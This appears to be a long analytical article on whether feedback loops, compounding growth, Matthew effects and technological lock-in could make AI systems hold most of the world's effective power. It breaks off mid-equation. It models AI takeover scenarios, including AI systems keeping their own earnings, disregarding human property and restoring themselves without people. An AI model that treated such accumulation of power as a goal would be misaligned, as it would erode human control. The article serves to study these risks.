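# Increasing returns and compounding capability as a driver toward AI dominance

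## What it means for power to flow to AI systems at a growing rate

Increasing returns and compounding capability are two ways artificial intelligence (AI) might gain power faster and faster. AI can do some of the work that produces AI. AI systems already write code for AI research, they can help design the chips they run on, and they earn money that pays for more chips. This is positive feedback, in which each gain increases the inputs to further gains. If the feedback is strong enough and lasts long enough, AI systems could outgrow the human economy and the institutions around it, until machines make most of the decisions that matter.

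People who take the possibility seriously disagree about how fast it would happen and which feedback loop matters most. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from 80,000 Hours, describes two camps. One, mostly people from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects AI systems to improve AI algorithms so quickly that an explosion in capability takes three to twelve months. The other, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to play a larger part and the explosion to take five to twenty years. The article acknowledges that most economists remain sceptical of anything so dramatic.

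### Power share and AI dominance

Power share is the fraction of total effective resources or influence held by one side, either AI systems or humans. AI dominance is a state in which AI systems together hold most of the effective power over what happens, whether or not one system leads the rest. This means an AI power share above one half.

AI systems hold a resource when their choices determine how it is used and no person can overrule them. A bank's fraud filter blocks payments, but the bank can retune it or switch it off, so the power stays with the bank.

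The word "effective" is needed because a resource is worth only what it can bring about, and that can change quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post. He wrote that if AI research capacity abruptly went from a small part of the world's resources to most of them, a company with 0.01% of those resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was not too likely. Still, a share of power calculated from today's prices could be badly misleading.

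Discussions of the subject often treat three developments as one: AI systems becoming more capable, a growing share of the world's resources going to AI, and control passing from humans to AI systems. The first can happen without the second, and the second without the third.

AI can grow quickly without earning a growing share of income, as an economic model by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) shows. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, they assume that AI grows faster than human cognitive work, but find that AI's share of income tends to zero as long as some essential task needs a person. When two inputs are both indispensable, the income goes to the scarcer one, and as AI becomes abundant, that is human thinking. Even after AI can do every essential task, the income in their model goes to physical capital, which includes chips and robots, rather than to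 AI software, because anyone who has the software can copy it onto whatever hardware exists.

Control is a separate question from capability, because somebody owns the chips and robots. Growiec and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, human-owned companies collect what AI earns. In the second, AI systems manage their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside humans. In the third, AI systems disregard human property altogether. AI can do all the essential work in each arrangement, so we could not distinguish them by measuring AI capability.

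### The share equation

Let A stand for the effective resources that AI systems hold and H for those that humans hold. The AI share is s = A/(A + H), and the odds s/(1 − s) equal A/H. Taking logarithms gives

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln A − ln H.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to time. The left side becomes (ds/dt)/(s(1 − s)). The right side becomes gA − gH, the growth rate of the AI side minus the growth rate of the human side. Hence

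ds/dt = s(1 − s)(gA − gH).

Suppose AI systems start with 1% of effective resources and humans hold the rest. If AI resources grow by 30% a year and human resources by 3%, the ratio of AI to human resources starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. AI systems and humans each hold half after about 20 years, and the AI share reaches 99% after about 39. (The equation uses continuous rates, so the gap in growth rates is ln 1.30 − ln 1.03 = 0.233, a little less than the 0.27 found by subtracting the percentages.) If AI resources grew by only 4% a year, AI systems would take about 476 years to reach half.

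The 30% rate is an illustration, not a forecast, although 80,000 Hours describes models by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 make total output grow at about that rate. Starting from a share of 0.1% instead of 1% adds only ten years to the first example.

In both examples, each side compounds, growing at a constant rate in proportion to what it already has, so neither example contains increasing returns. A lasting gap between the two rates is enough for dominance. Because of the factor s(1 − s), the AI share rises faster each year until it passes one half, then slows. In the first example, it rises by about 0.23 percentage points a year at the start and by about 5.8 points a year when it passes one half. Power can therefore flow to AI systems at a growing rate while both growth rates stay constant, and an upward-bending curve of AI's share would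 not by itself be evidence of increasing returns.

Increasing returns matter because they widen the gap between the two growth rates. In the slow case, with growth of 4% against 3%, the AI share takes 476 years to reach half. If that gap widens by a tenth of its size every year, the time falls to about 40 years, by which point the AI side is growing at about 61% a year. If the wide gap in the first example instead narrows by a tenth of its size every year, the AI share levels off at about 8%.

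Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply a rule from population biology to AI lineages, which are families of AI systems that pass on a policy from one generation to the next. The logarithm of one type's size relative to another's, divided by the number of generations, converges to the difference in their growth rates, so the faster-growing type eventually outnumbers the slower by any given factor. They count 25 to 120 AI generations, each a cycle of training and deployment, within one human generation, which gives small advantages per cycle many chances to compound.

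Lo and Zhao's model also shows that the share equation assumes gA does not depend on H. At present, AI systems rely on people to repair and restart them after failures. Lo and Zhao find that when AI lineages cannot restore themselves, a declining human population also reduces AI reproduction. Under their assumptions, AI then cannot drive human numbers to zero, but this protection ends if AI lineages become able to restore themselves.

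A second assumption is that neither side gives anything to the other. Suppose humans hand over a fraction τ of what they still hold each year. The equation gains a term:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(gA − gH) + τ(1 − s).

With no growth gap and τ at 2%, an AI share of 1% reaches half in about 34 years. The increase comes entirely from transfer of control and needs no feedback. Growiec and colleagues mention that managers may voluntarily grant authority to AI under pressure to win market share and raise profits.

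### Slowing, exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

Whether a gap in growth rates lasts depends on how past growth affects further growth. Economists measure such effects with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂ln Y/∂ln X. If Y = X^a, the elasticity is a, so doubling the input doubles the output when a is 1 but raises it by only 41% when a is 0.5.

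Feedback enters when the output is the input's own growth. Let X be some stock, say the quality of AI algorithms, and let its yearly improvement depend on its level:

dX/dt = cX^ε.

Here ε is the elasticity of improvement with respect to the level already reached. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, cX^(ε − 1), which has three regimes, with ε below, equal to or above one. The table starts each regime at size 1 with an initial growth rate of 10% a year.

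| Elasticity ε | Growth rate as X rises | Size after 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls (slowing growth) | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 | constant (exponential growth) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | rises (faster than exponential) | 4 | 16 | 400 |

For most of the first decade, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the rows apart. The formula in the bottom row goes to infinity at year 20, which nothing physical can do, so some limit must make the formula fail before then. The top row never stops growing, but its growth rate drops below 3% after about 48 years. If an AI side with a 1% share grew along that path while humans grew at 3%, its share would peak below 3% and then decline.

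In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Their weaker and more realistic notion is self-sustaining acceleration, growth that keeps speeding up even when all outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, are held fixed. They warn that elasticities may not stay constant. A system could be in the bottom row for a while, then run short of something and move to the top row.

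### Three kinds of increasing returns

Increasing returns means that each further unit yields more than the last, and arguments about AI slide between at least three kinds of unit.

With increasing returns to scale, doubling every input more than doubles the output. One source of increasing returns in AI is that training a frontier model costs a great deal and copying it costs almost nothing, so a larger operation spreads the fixed cost over more use. Growiec and colleagues trace winner-takes-most competition and natural monopoly to this. 80,000 Hours explains that constant returns to scale, where doubling every input exactly doubles output, are enough for fast exponential growth if the economy can build robots that replace workers. An economy today can reinvest its output in factories but cannot build more workers, and a bigger factory with the same staff does not produce proportionally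 more. Such robots would remove that limit.

Increasing returns to adoption depend on the number of users. A telephone is more useful when more people own one, and a programming tool with many users attracts more add-ons. Urn models, in which each draw changes the odds of the next, describe this process mathematically. These returns determine which product or firm wins, and they can be strong even in a market that is hardly growing.

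The third kind of increasing returns comes from research effort. It is measured by the return to research, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI systems do the research on a fixed number of chips, a return above one means that doubling the effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so the next doubling arrives sooner. With a return below one, each doubling takes longer than the last. Increasing returns of this kind could speed up AI progress without any new chip factories, and a company can have the other two kinds without having this one.

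### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might take over is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, whom Lo and Zhao quote, supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on the lower animals. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers, so "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

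The idea of this feedback mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was capable enough for people to use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and machines would take over the problems of science and technology. He suspected that a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was near a critical size, so the transition would be very short. He also guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, to within a factor of 1.5.

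*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the statement that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argues that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

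Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine can outdo every human designer even as each improvement becomes harder to find than the last, or as some other input runs short. Good's argument establishes that a loop would exist, but not what its elasticity would be.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, centers on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much new thinking capacity a mind gains by using its present capacity to improve itself. He illustrated these returns with a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron produces. If k is below one, the reaction dies out (an intelligence "fizzle"). If k is slightly above one, the reaction grows at the steady pace of a world economy ("combustion"), and if k is far above one,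 it explodes. Yudkowsky distinguished this from a general economic speed-up, such as the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy of emulated human brains that doubles within months but contains no mind smarter than a person.

Yudkowsky's k is a different quantity from elasticity. A constant k above one gives only exponential growth, and for a given k, the length of each cycle determines how fast that growth is. In the Chicago pile of 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI also has fast and slow cycles. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, training a new leading model takes about three months, while building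 a new chip factory takes years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument from intelligence to power in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) tightens this definition to having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reconstructs his argument as follows. Machine intelligence has low recalcitrance, meaning it is easy to improve, so a self-improving system goes through an intelligence explosion, gains a decisive strategic advantage and determines the fate of humanity. The critique objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified. Power share is also hard to quantify, though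 less so, because nobody measures it directly and every proxy, such as income or computing hardware, leaves something out.

A decisive strategic advantage belongs to one party, which need not be an AI system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which advanced AI yields novel weapons that give their owner this advantage. A government in that position would dominate the world without AI systems being dominant. AI dominance also doesn't require a single winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any leader would get far enough ahead, partly because well-resourced rivals could steal a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Such theft would shrink the leader's margin and give more parties access to the strongest AI systems, without reducing those systems' combined share of power.

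### The argument in six premises

The argument that feedback leads to AI dominance depends on all six of its premises. The first three concern gA in the share equation, and the fourth concerns gH. The last two concern the transfer of control, which a growth model does not determine.

1. AI output feeds back into AI capability or resources. Forethought separates three loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI with robots builds more chips. Revenue that pays for more computing is a further one.

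2. The feedback is strong enough to sustain or speed up growth. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that current loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. Sustained exponential growth would also satisfy the premise, provided it stays ahead of the human side.

3. Diminishing returns and resource limits bind too late to prevent dominance. Some limit will bind eventually, so what matters is how far the AI side has got by then. If AI resources grow tenfold relative to human ones and stop, a 1% share becomes about 9%. If they grow a thousandfold and stop, it becomes about 91%.

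4. Humans, including humans who use AI, do not keep pace. Nothing fixes human growth at 3%. People with AI tools, or with shares in AI companies, gain as AI improves. Were the human side to grow at 25% a year, an AI side growing at 30% would need about 117 years, and not 20, to get from 1% to half.

5. The gains accrue to AI systems and not only to their owners. If shareholders and governments can still direct the machines and take the proceeds, the first four premises describe some humans becoming very rich.

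6. The advantage converts into lasting power. Wealth invites seizure. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano judged it significantly more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that such a firm would start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. AI systems that held most of the world's resources would have to be able to keep them.

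## Matthew effects and lock-in: how an early lead can reinforce itself

An early lead may itself cause a lasting gap in growth rates. If whoever is ahead receives more of what comes next, a small early advantage could become a large one without any difference in merit. Sociologists call this tendency the Matthew effect. Economists study lock-in, where self-reinforcing adoption has made switching to an alternative too costly to happen unaided. Whether leaders end up with everything, as people often infer from both ideas, depends largely on one exponent, which can be estimated very roughly from a few experiments.

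### Credit in science

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the effect in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that begins "For unto every one that hath shall be given". Much of his material came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. This happened mainly with joint papers and with discoveries that two people made independently. Early in his career, one physicist watched famous colleagues take credit for things he had also worked out, and later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

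The effect has a practical cause. Merton reports that any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so readers used an author's name to decide what to read. Editors could do the same. A committee of the British Association turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

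Merton also described a version that involves resources, which he called cumulative advantage: "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". In the share equation, this is a growth gap in favour of the current leader. In Merton's figures for American science, six universities produced 22% of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of the doctoral graduates who later won Nobel prizes.

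Those figures can't establish that early advantage caused later success, because the six universities may have attracted the most talented students. More generally, a run of successes can occur because the first led to the rest or because unobserved ability led to all of them, and the successes alone don't show which happened.

### Why "success breeds success" does not imply dominance

The Pólya urn is a standard probability model of pure feedback, with no differences in ability. The urn contains balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. The probability that the added ball is a given colour therefore equals that colour's current share of the urn.

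Suppose red has 6 balls out of 10. With probability 0.6 it moves to 7 out of 11, and with probability 0.4 it stays at 6 and falls to 6 out of 11. Its expected share after the draw is (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6)/11, which is 0.6 again. For a side with a balls out of N, the same calculation gives

(a/N) × (a + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − a/N) × a/(N + 1) = a/N.

This holds at every draw, so the expected share stays the same. The actual share varies a lot at first, then less as each new ball becomes a smaller part of the total, and eventually settles at a random value. Starting from 6 against 4, red's final share has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Red ends up behind about a quarter of the time and with more than 90% less than 1% of the time. If the urn starts with 60 against 40, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05.

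In this urn, every success makes the next one more likely, but the leader's expected share stays the same because both sides grow at the same expected rate in proportion to their size. If AI held 1% of a market under these rules, its expected share would stay at 1%.

Dominance needs stronger feedback than the linear urn provides. In a more general model, a side's chance of receiving the next unit is proportional to its size raised to a power m, and the linear urn is the case where m = 1.

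| m | Leader's chance of the next unit at 60/40 | Long-run outcome for two equally attractive sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | equal shares, whatever the start |
| 1 | 60% | random shares, with early draws mattering most |
| 2 | 69% | one side receives every unit after some point |

The last column is based on theorems in Gottfried and Grosskinsky's *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023). Monopoly in this strict sense occurs if and only if m is above 1.

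The reason is easiest to see if each side grows independently, and a side with k units waits a random time, averaging 1/k^m, before it gains another. The order in which the two sides gain units then has the same probabilities as in the urn. At m = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so a side gains infinitely many units in a finite time. When the first side does this, the other has gained only finitely many, so from some point on every new unit in the urn goes to the first side. At m = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose sum has no limit, so neither side gains infinitely many units in a finite time. The exponent m is the elasticity of a side's growth with respect to its own size, and monopoly in the urn corresponds to faster-than-exponential growth in the growth equation.

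Above m = 1, a very small lead can decide the outcome. With m = 2 and one unit on each side at the start, one side wins every draw about 54% of the time. In a larger market, a theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review implies that a lead of 5,048 to 4,952 gives the leader about a 95% chance of eventual monopoly. Oliveira (2018) proves in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that a side that starts with more than half of a large number of units will very probably never fall much below that share.

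The losing side can still hold on for a long time. The number of units it wins has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large values are not especially rare, so a market that two suppliers have shared for years could still be heading for monopoly. Having many adopters choose at once, before they can see each other's choices, does little to prevent this. According to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018), when balls arrive in batches and m is above 1, one bin still gets all but a negligible number of them. If the batches grow fast enough, however, the losing bin may keep receiving a small number of balls.

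### A Matthew effect protects the incumbent

In most activities, people have the early lead over AI systems. They hold nearly all the positions, and existing practices suit them. Strong feedback that favors the larger side would therefore work against AI.

The urn model can account for a difference in quality if each side's weight is its size to the power m, multiplied by a number for its intrinsic attractiveness. The table assumes that AI does 1% of some kind of work and people do 99%. It shows the chance that the next task goes to AI, first when the two are equally attractive and then when AI is twice as attractive. The last column shows AI's eventual share in the second case, if the market is large enough for luck to average out.

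| m | Chance, equally attractive | Chance, AI twice as attractive | AI share in the long run, AI twice as attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 17% | 80% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | close to 100% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | close to 0% |

AI can overcome an early human lead more easily when feedback is weak. With strong feedback (m = 2), a side that is twice as attractive as its rival gains share only if it has more than a third of the market. To gain share from 1%, AI would have to be more than 99 times as attractive. With weak feedback (m = 0.5), being twice as attractive eventually brings AI to 80% of the market, however large the human side's early lead.

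So the Matthew effect poorly explains how AI systems would first overtake people, which would require a quality advantage or a transfer from outside. Strong feedback could matter greatly afterwards, because the same arithmetic that holds AI back at 1% would hold people back once AI was well ahead.

### What experiments say about the exponent

Three groups of researchers have separated feedback from hidden ability, two by experiment and one by exploiting a funding cut-off.

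Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting from zero. They could then see how much a song's success varied by luck, which nobody can do in an ordinary market because its history happens only once. The downloads of people who saw no counts provided a measure of quality.

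The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, participants who could see the counts also saw the songs ranked by popularity, which made the signal stronger. In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. It was also less predictable, since a song's market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second run. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result.

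The researchers recruited so many people partly to ensure that each world reached a reasonably steady state. Shares that settle at different values in different worlds look more like the result of a linear urn process than of one heading toward monopoly. But a participant could download several songs, and downloading a song does not improve it, so the music market lacks a kind of feedback that most technologies have.

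Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang and two colleagues handed out successes at random on real websites. They donated to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, rated product reviews on Epinions as very helpful, gave awards to productive Wikipedia editors and signed petitions on Change.org. A university announcement, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), reports the results.

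| Site | Later success | Without the boost | With the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | a further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | review rated very helpful after two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | an award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | at least one more signature | 52% | 66% |

Chance decided who received the boost, so differences in merit cannot easily explain these gaps. The researchers then tested whether a larger head start would help more. On Kickstarter, 32% of projects that received nothing from the experimenters attracted a later donor, compared with 74% of projects with one planted donor and 87% of those with four (quoted in Healy, 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). The difference between one and four planted donors was not statistically significant.

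Percentages cannot exceed 100, so they may understate the benefit of a bigger start. If later donors arrive independently at a steady rate, 74% corresponds to an average of 1.35 later donors per project and 87% to 2.04. A head start four times as large then yields about 1.5 times as many later donors, which implies an m of roughly 0.3. This estimate is crude, and the true value could be much lower or higher because the difference between the two percentages is so uncertain. Even so, the estimate is far from the values that produce monopoly.

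The boost had no statistically significant effect on the rate of petition signing, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 closely matched petitions and varied the number of planted signatures over a wider range. Signing rose steadily with the size of the head start, so the feedback was real, but they describe the effect as small in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (2016).

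Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch research grant programme that ranks recent PhDs by review score and funds everyone above a line. Applicants just above and just below the line have nearly the same scores, so which side they land on is close to luck. Of those just above it, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below. Not counting the first grant of €250,000, those just above the line had received on average about €40,000 more funding after four years and €180,000 more after eight.

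The first grant did not lead to better measured research, as publications and citations showed no jump at the funding line either before or after the competition. Part of the gap in mid-career grants arose because only 40% of near-losers applied for one, against 59% of near-winners. Dividing each group's success rate by its application rate gives about 25 grants per hundred near-losers who applied and 44 per hundred near-winners who applied. By that arithmetic, roughly two fifths of the proportional gap came from differences in applying. Those who reapply are not a random sample, though, and applicants near the line in one country may not be typical of other applicants.

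The way these gaps grew over time is further evidence about the exponent m. According to *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025), a chance success in van de Rijt's experiments multiplied later success by a mostly stable factor, and the Dutch winners went on to collect money at about twice the losers' rate. The linear urn predicts a stable multiplier. If m were well above 1, the multiplier would rise as the winners pulled ahead.

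The evidence suggests that m is near or below 1 for recognition and research money. That is enough to produce lasting and undeserved inequality, but not enough for one side to take everything. Technologies could behave differently because they can improve with use.

### Arthur's model of adoption

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, set out the standard model of lock-in. According to the Santa Fe Institute's page on Arthur, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. It appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

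Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, cannot wait, and keep whatever they choose. Half are R types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S types, who naturally prefer B. An R adopter receives a payoff of a_R + r·n_A from A and b_R + r·n_B from B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already adopted each. An S adopter's payoffs are a_S + s·n_A and b_S + s·n_B. If r and s are positive, returns rise with adoption.

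In a numerical example, technology A is initially worth 10 to an R adopter and technology B is worth 8. To an S adopter, A is initially worth 7 and B is worth 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose.

At the start, every R adopter takes A and every S adopter takes B, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. If B gets 20 ahead, its larger following adds 2 to its relative value, which cancels an R adopter's preference for A. If a tie counts as a switch, both types choose B from then on, and B's lead grows with every arrival. If A gets 30 ahead, S adopters switch to A and B gets no more adopters.

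A random walk between two barriers is certain to hit one eventually. A wins with probability 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, and on average one technology locks in after 20 × 30 = 600 adopters. If each earlier adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, the barriers would be at 10 and 15, and lock-in would take about 150 adopters. With diminishing returns, where r and s are negative, adopters turn to whichever technology is behind, and the two end up with equal shares.

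Arthur drew four properties from the case of increasing returns.

1. The outcome may be inefficient. Suppose all adopters are alike and A is worth 10 plus 0.1 per earlier adopter, while B is worth 9 plus 0.3. Everyone chooses A. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would by then have been worth 39.

2. The outcome becomes inflexible. In that example, the next adopter compares an A worth 20 with an untried B worth 9, so a small subsidy for B changes nothing. A large enough subsidy could push everyone over to B.

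3. Nobody can predict the winner. An observer who knew every payoff in the example with two types could work out the 40% but could not say which technology would win.

4. The process is non-ergodic, which means that small early events do not average out. The accident of who arrived first can decide the outcome for good.

Lock-in also depends on the benefits of adoption lasting long enough. Arthur notes that if learning runs out and payoffs level off, both technologies can share the market. Some technologies become more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does once the best dam sites are taken. Arthur's model also leaves out owners who could cut prices to win customers and adopters who could change their minds. Expectations, however, make lock-in more likely, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it early. Arthur found in his 1989 article that even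 rational expectations can strengthen this tendency.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it, long after the original reason for it had gone. A rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, was reportedly 35% faster but was never widely adopted.

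*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the keyboard layout a famous example of lock-in. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the gain from retraining typists on the Dvorak layout covered the cost of retraining within about ten days of full-time work.

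Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's tests were poorly controlled and that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, appeared to have been involved in them. A 1956 test for the US government had found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard. They added that QWERTY had won its position against many rival keyboards in its early years.

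In a later article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, history decides between outcomes but nobody is worse off. Arthur's example of clocks fits this description. The hands of the 1433 Uccello clock in Florence cathedral turn anticlockwise, and clocks would work just as well today if that convention had won. In the second degree, people make a sensible choice with the information they have and later regret it, but switching would cost more than it is worth. In the third, people fail to reach a better outcome that was known and feasible at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two are common but doubted the third, because an entrepreneur could usually profit by arranging the switch.

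Their criticism seriously weakens QWERTY as proof that markets get stuck with bad technology, but it does not show that early events have no lasting effect or that people can leave an established standard cheaply. As *Path Dependence* explains, a railway gauge is more valuable to one railway when more connecting railways use it. This is true even if the gauge was a poor choice.

Reliance on AI could matter even under the two degrees of path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis accept. People across an economy might hand work to AI systems through a series of sensible decisions, each saving money, and end up unable to take the work back at an acceptable cost. This could happen even if AI is not the inferior technology. Their argument about entrepreneurs is also less reassuring here, because an entrepreneur profits from a switch that saves customers money, while the benefit of keeping people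 in control would go largely to people who are not paying customers.

### Lock-in to one supplier and lock-in to AI

Increasing returns can favour one AI supplier over another, or AI systems in general over people. Only the second effect directly raises the AI share, but several mechanisms have both effects, to different degrees.

Fixed costs are the simplest case. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 an hour to run. Each hour of work costs $11 in total if the model works 100 million hours, and $2 if it works a billion. If two suppliers each train such a model and split the billion hours, each hour costs $3, so a larger supplier has an edge over a smaller one. All of these suppliers also have an edge over people that grows with use, because every additional accountant needs years of training, while an additional copy of a trained model needs only hardware. The edge eventually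 levels off, since at 10 billion hours the cost is $1.10 an hour and further use can save at most another ten cents. The same levelling off allowed both of Arthur's technologies to survive, but by the time it happens here, the price may already be far below a human wage.

Learning by use has a well-known form in AI, the data flywheel. Customers generate data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more customers. Suppose quality is proportional to the number of users raised to the power b, and the odds that a new customer picks one supplier over another equal the ratio of their qualities raised to the power c. The odds then equal the ratio of user numbers raised to the power bc, so the urn's exponent m is bc. The flywheel leads to monopoly only if bc is greater than 1.

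If b is 0.1, doubling the number of users improves quality by about 7%, and a supplier with a 60/40 lead has a product about 4% better than its rival's. To pull away, the leader would have to win more than 60% of new customers with that 4% advantage. This might happen where buyers can easily compare products and care about little besides quality, but probably not where price, privacy or habit also matters. Both exponents can be measured, b from how errors fall as usage data accumulate and c from how customers respond when one product overtakes another.

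A feedback loop between use and improvement can help AI compete with human workers even if it is too weak to give one supplier a monopoly. When an employee corrects an AI system's draft, the correction contains information about how to do the employee's job. If suppliers train on such corrections, AI gets better at that occupation whichever supplier ends up ahead. People also learn from practice, but they get less of it as they delegate more work to AI.

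Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others adopt it, at first favour people. Contracts, courts and offices all developed around human participants. A newcomer that needed a separate network of its own would face the dismal odds in the bottom row of the earlier table. AI systems can avoid much of this disadvantage because they can read human documents and use human software. Suppose AI benefits from the whole network, its own part and the human part, while people benefit only from the human part. At m = 2 and a 1% share, the chance that the next task goes to AI rises from 0.01% to about 50%. (The urn theorems no longer apply, since they require each side's attractiveness to depend only on its own size.)

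Compatibility may not work equally well in the other direction. If two firms let AI systems negotiate their routine contracts, a round of offers might take seconds. A third firm that insists on human negotiators would slow every deal it joins, and its disadvantage would grow as more of its partners switched. This resembles Arthur's barrier, where firms that prefer people keep using them until AI has a large enough lead in adoption, then switch. The process requires no dominant supplier, only a common way for different suppliers' systems to deal with each other.

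Institutions that adapt to AI can make the change hard to undo. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million a year for a team that handles claims and can buy an AI service for $700,000. The switch costs $500,000 and pays for itself in 20 months. The insurer lets the team go and redesigns its records for machines. Some years later the supplier raises its price to $1.2 million. Hiring and training a new team would cost $1.5 million and save $200,000 a year, so the insurer would need seven and a half years to recover the cost. It stays with AI, although it would never have adopted the service at the new price.

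The insurer could still switch to another AI supplier. Portable data and interfaces that work with any model would make switching cheap and keep the price down. They would also make it safer to give up the human team, since a customer with several AI suppliers available risks less by depending on any one of them. Measures that make it easier to change suppliers can therefore speed up lock-in to AI.

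## Self-improvement: AI that speeds up AI research

In Good's loop, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. The loop improves the technology itself, whereas adoption can help a technology win a market even if it doesn't improve. Until recently, most of the evidence on the loop's strength came from public benchmarks and guesses about what companies were doing. In 2026 companies published more of their own measurements, and outside researchers spent 11 weeks with one company's internal data.

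### The research equation

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency, E, as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so E doubles when the computing needed halves. On their figures, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

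Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

dE/dt = c·R^a·E^(1 − b).

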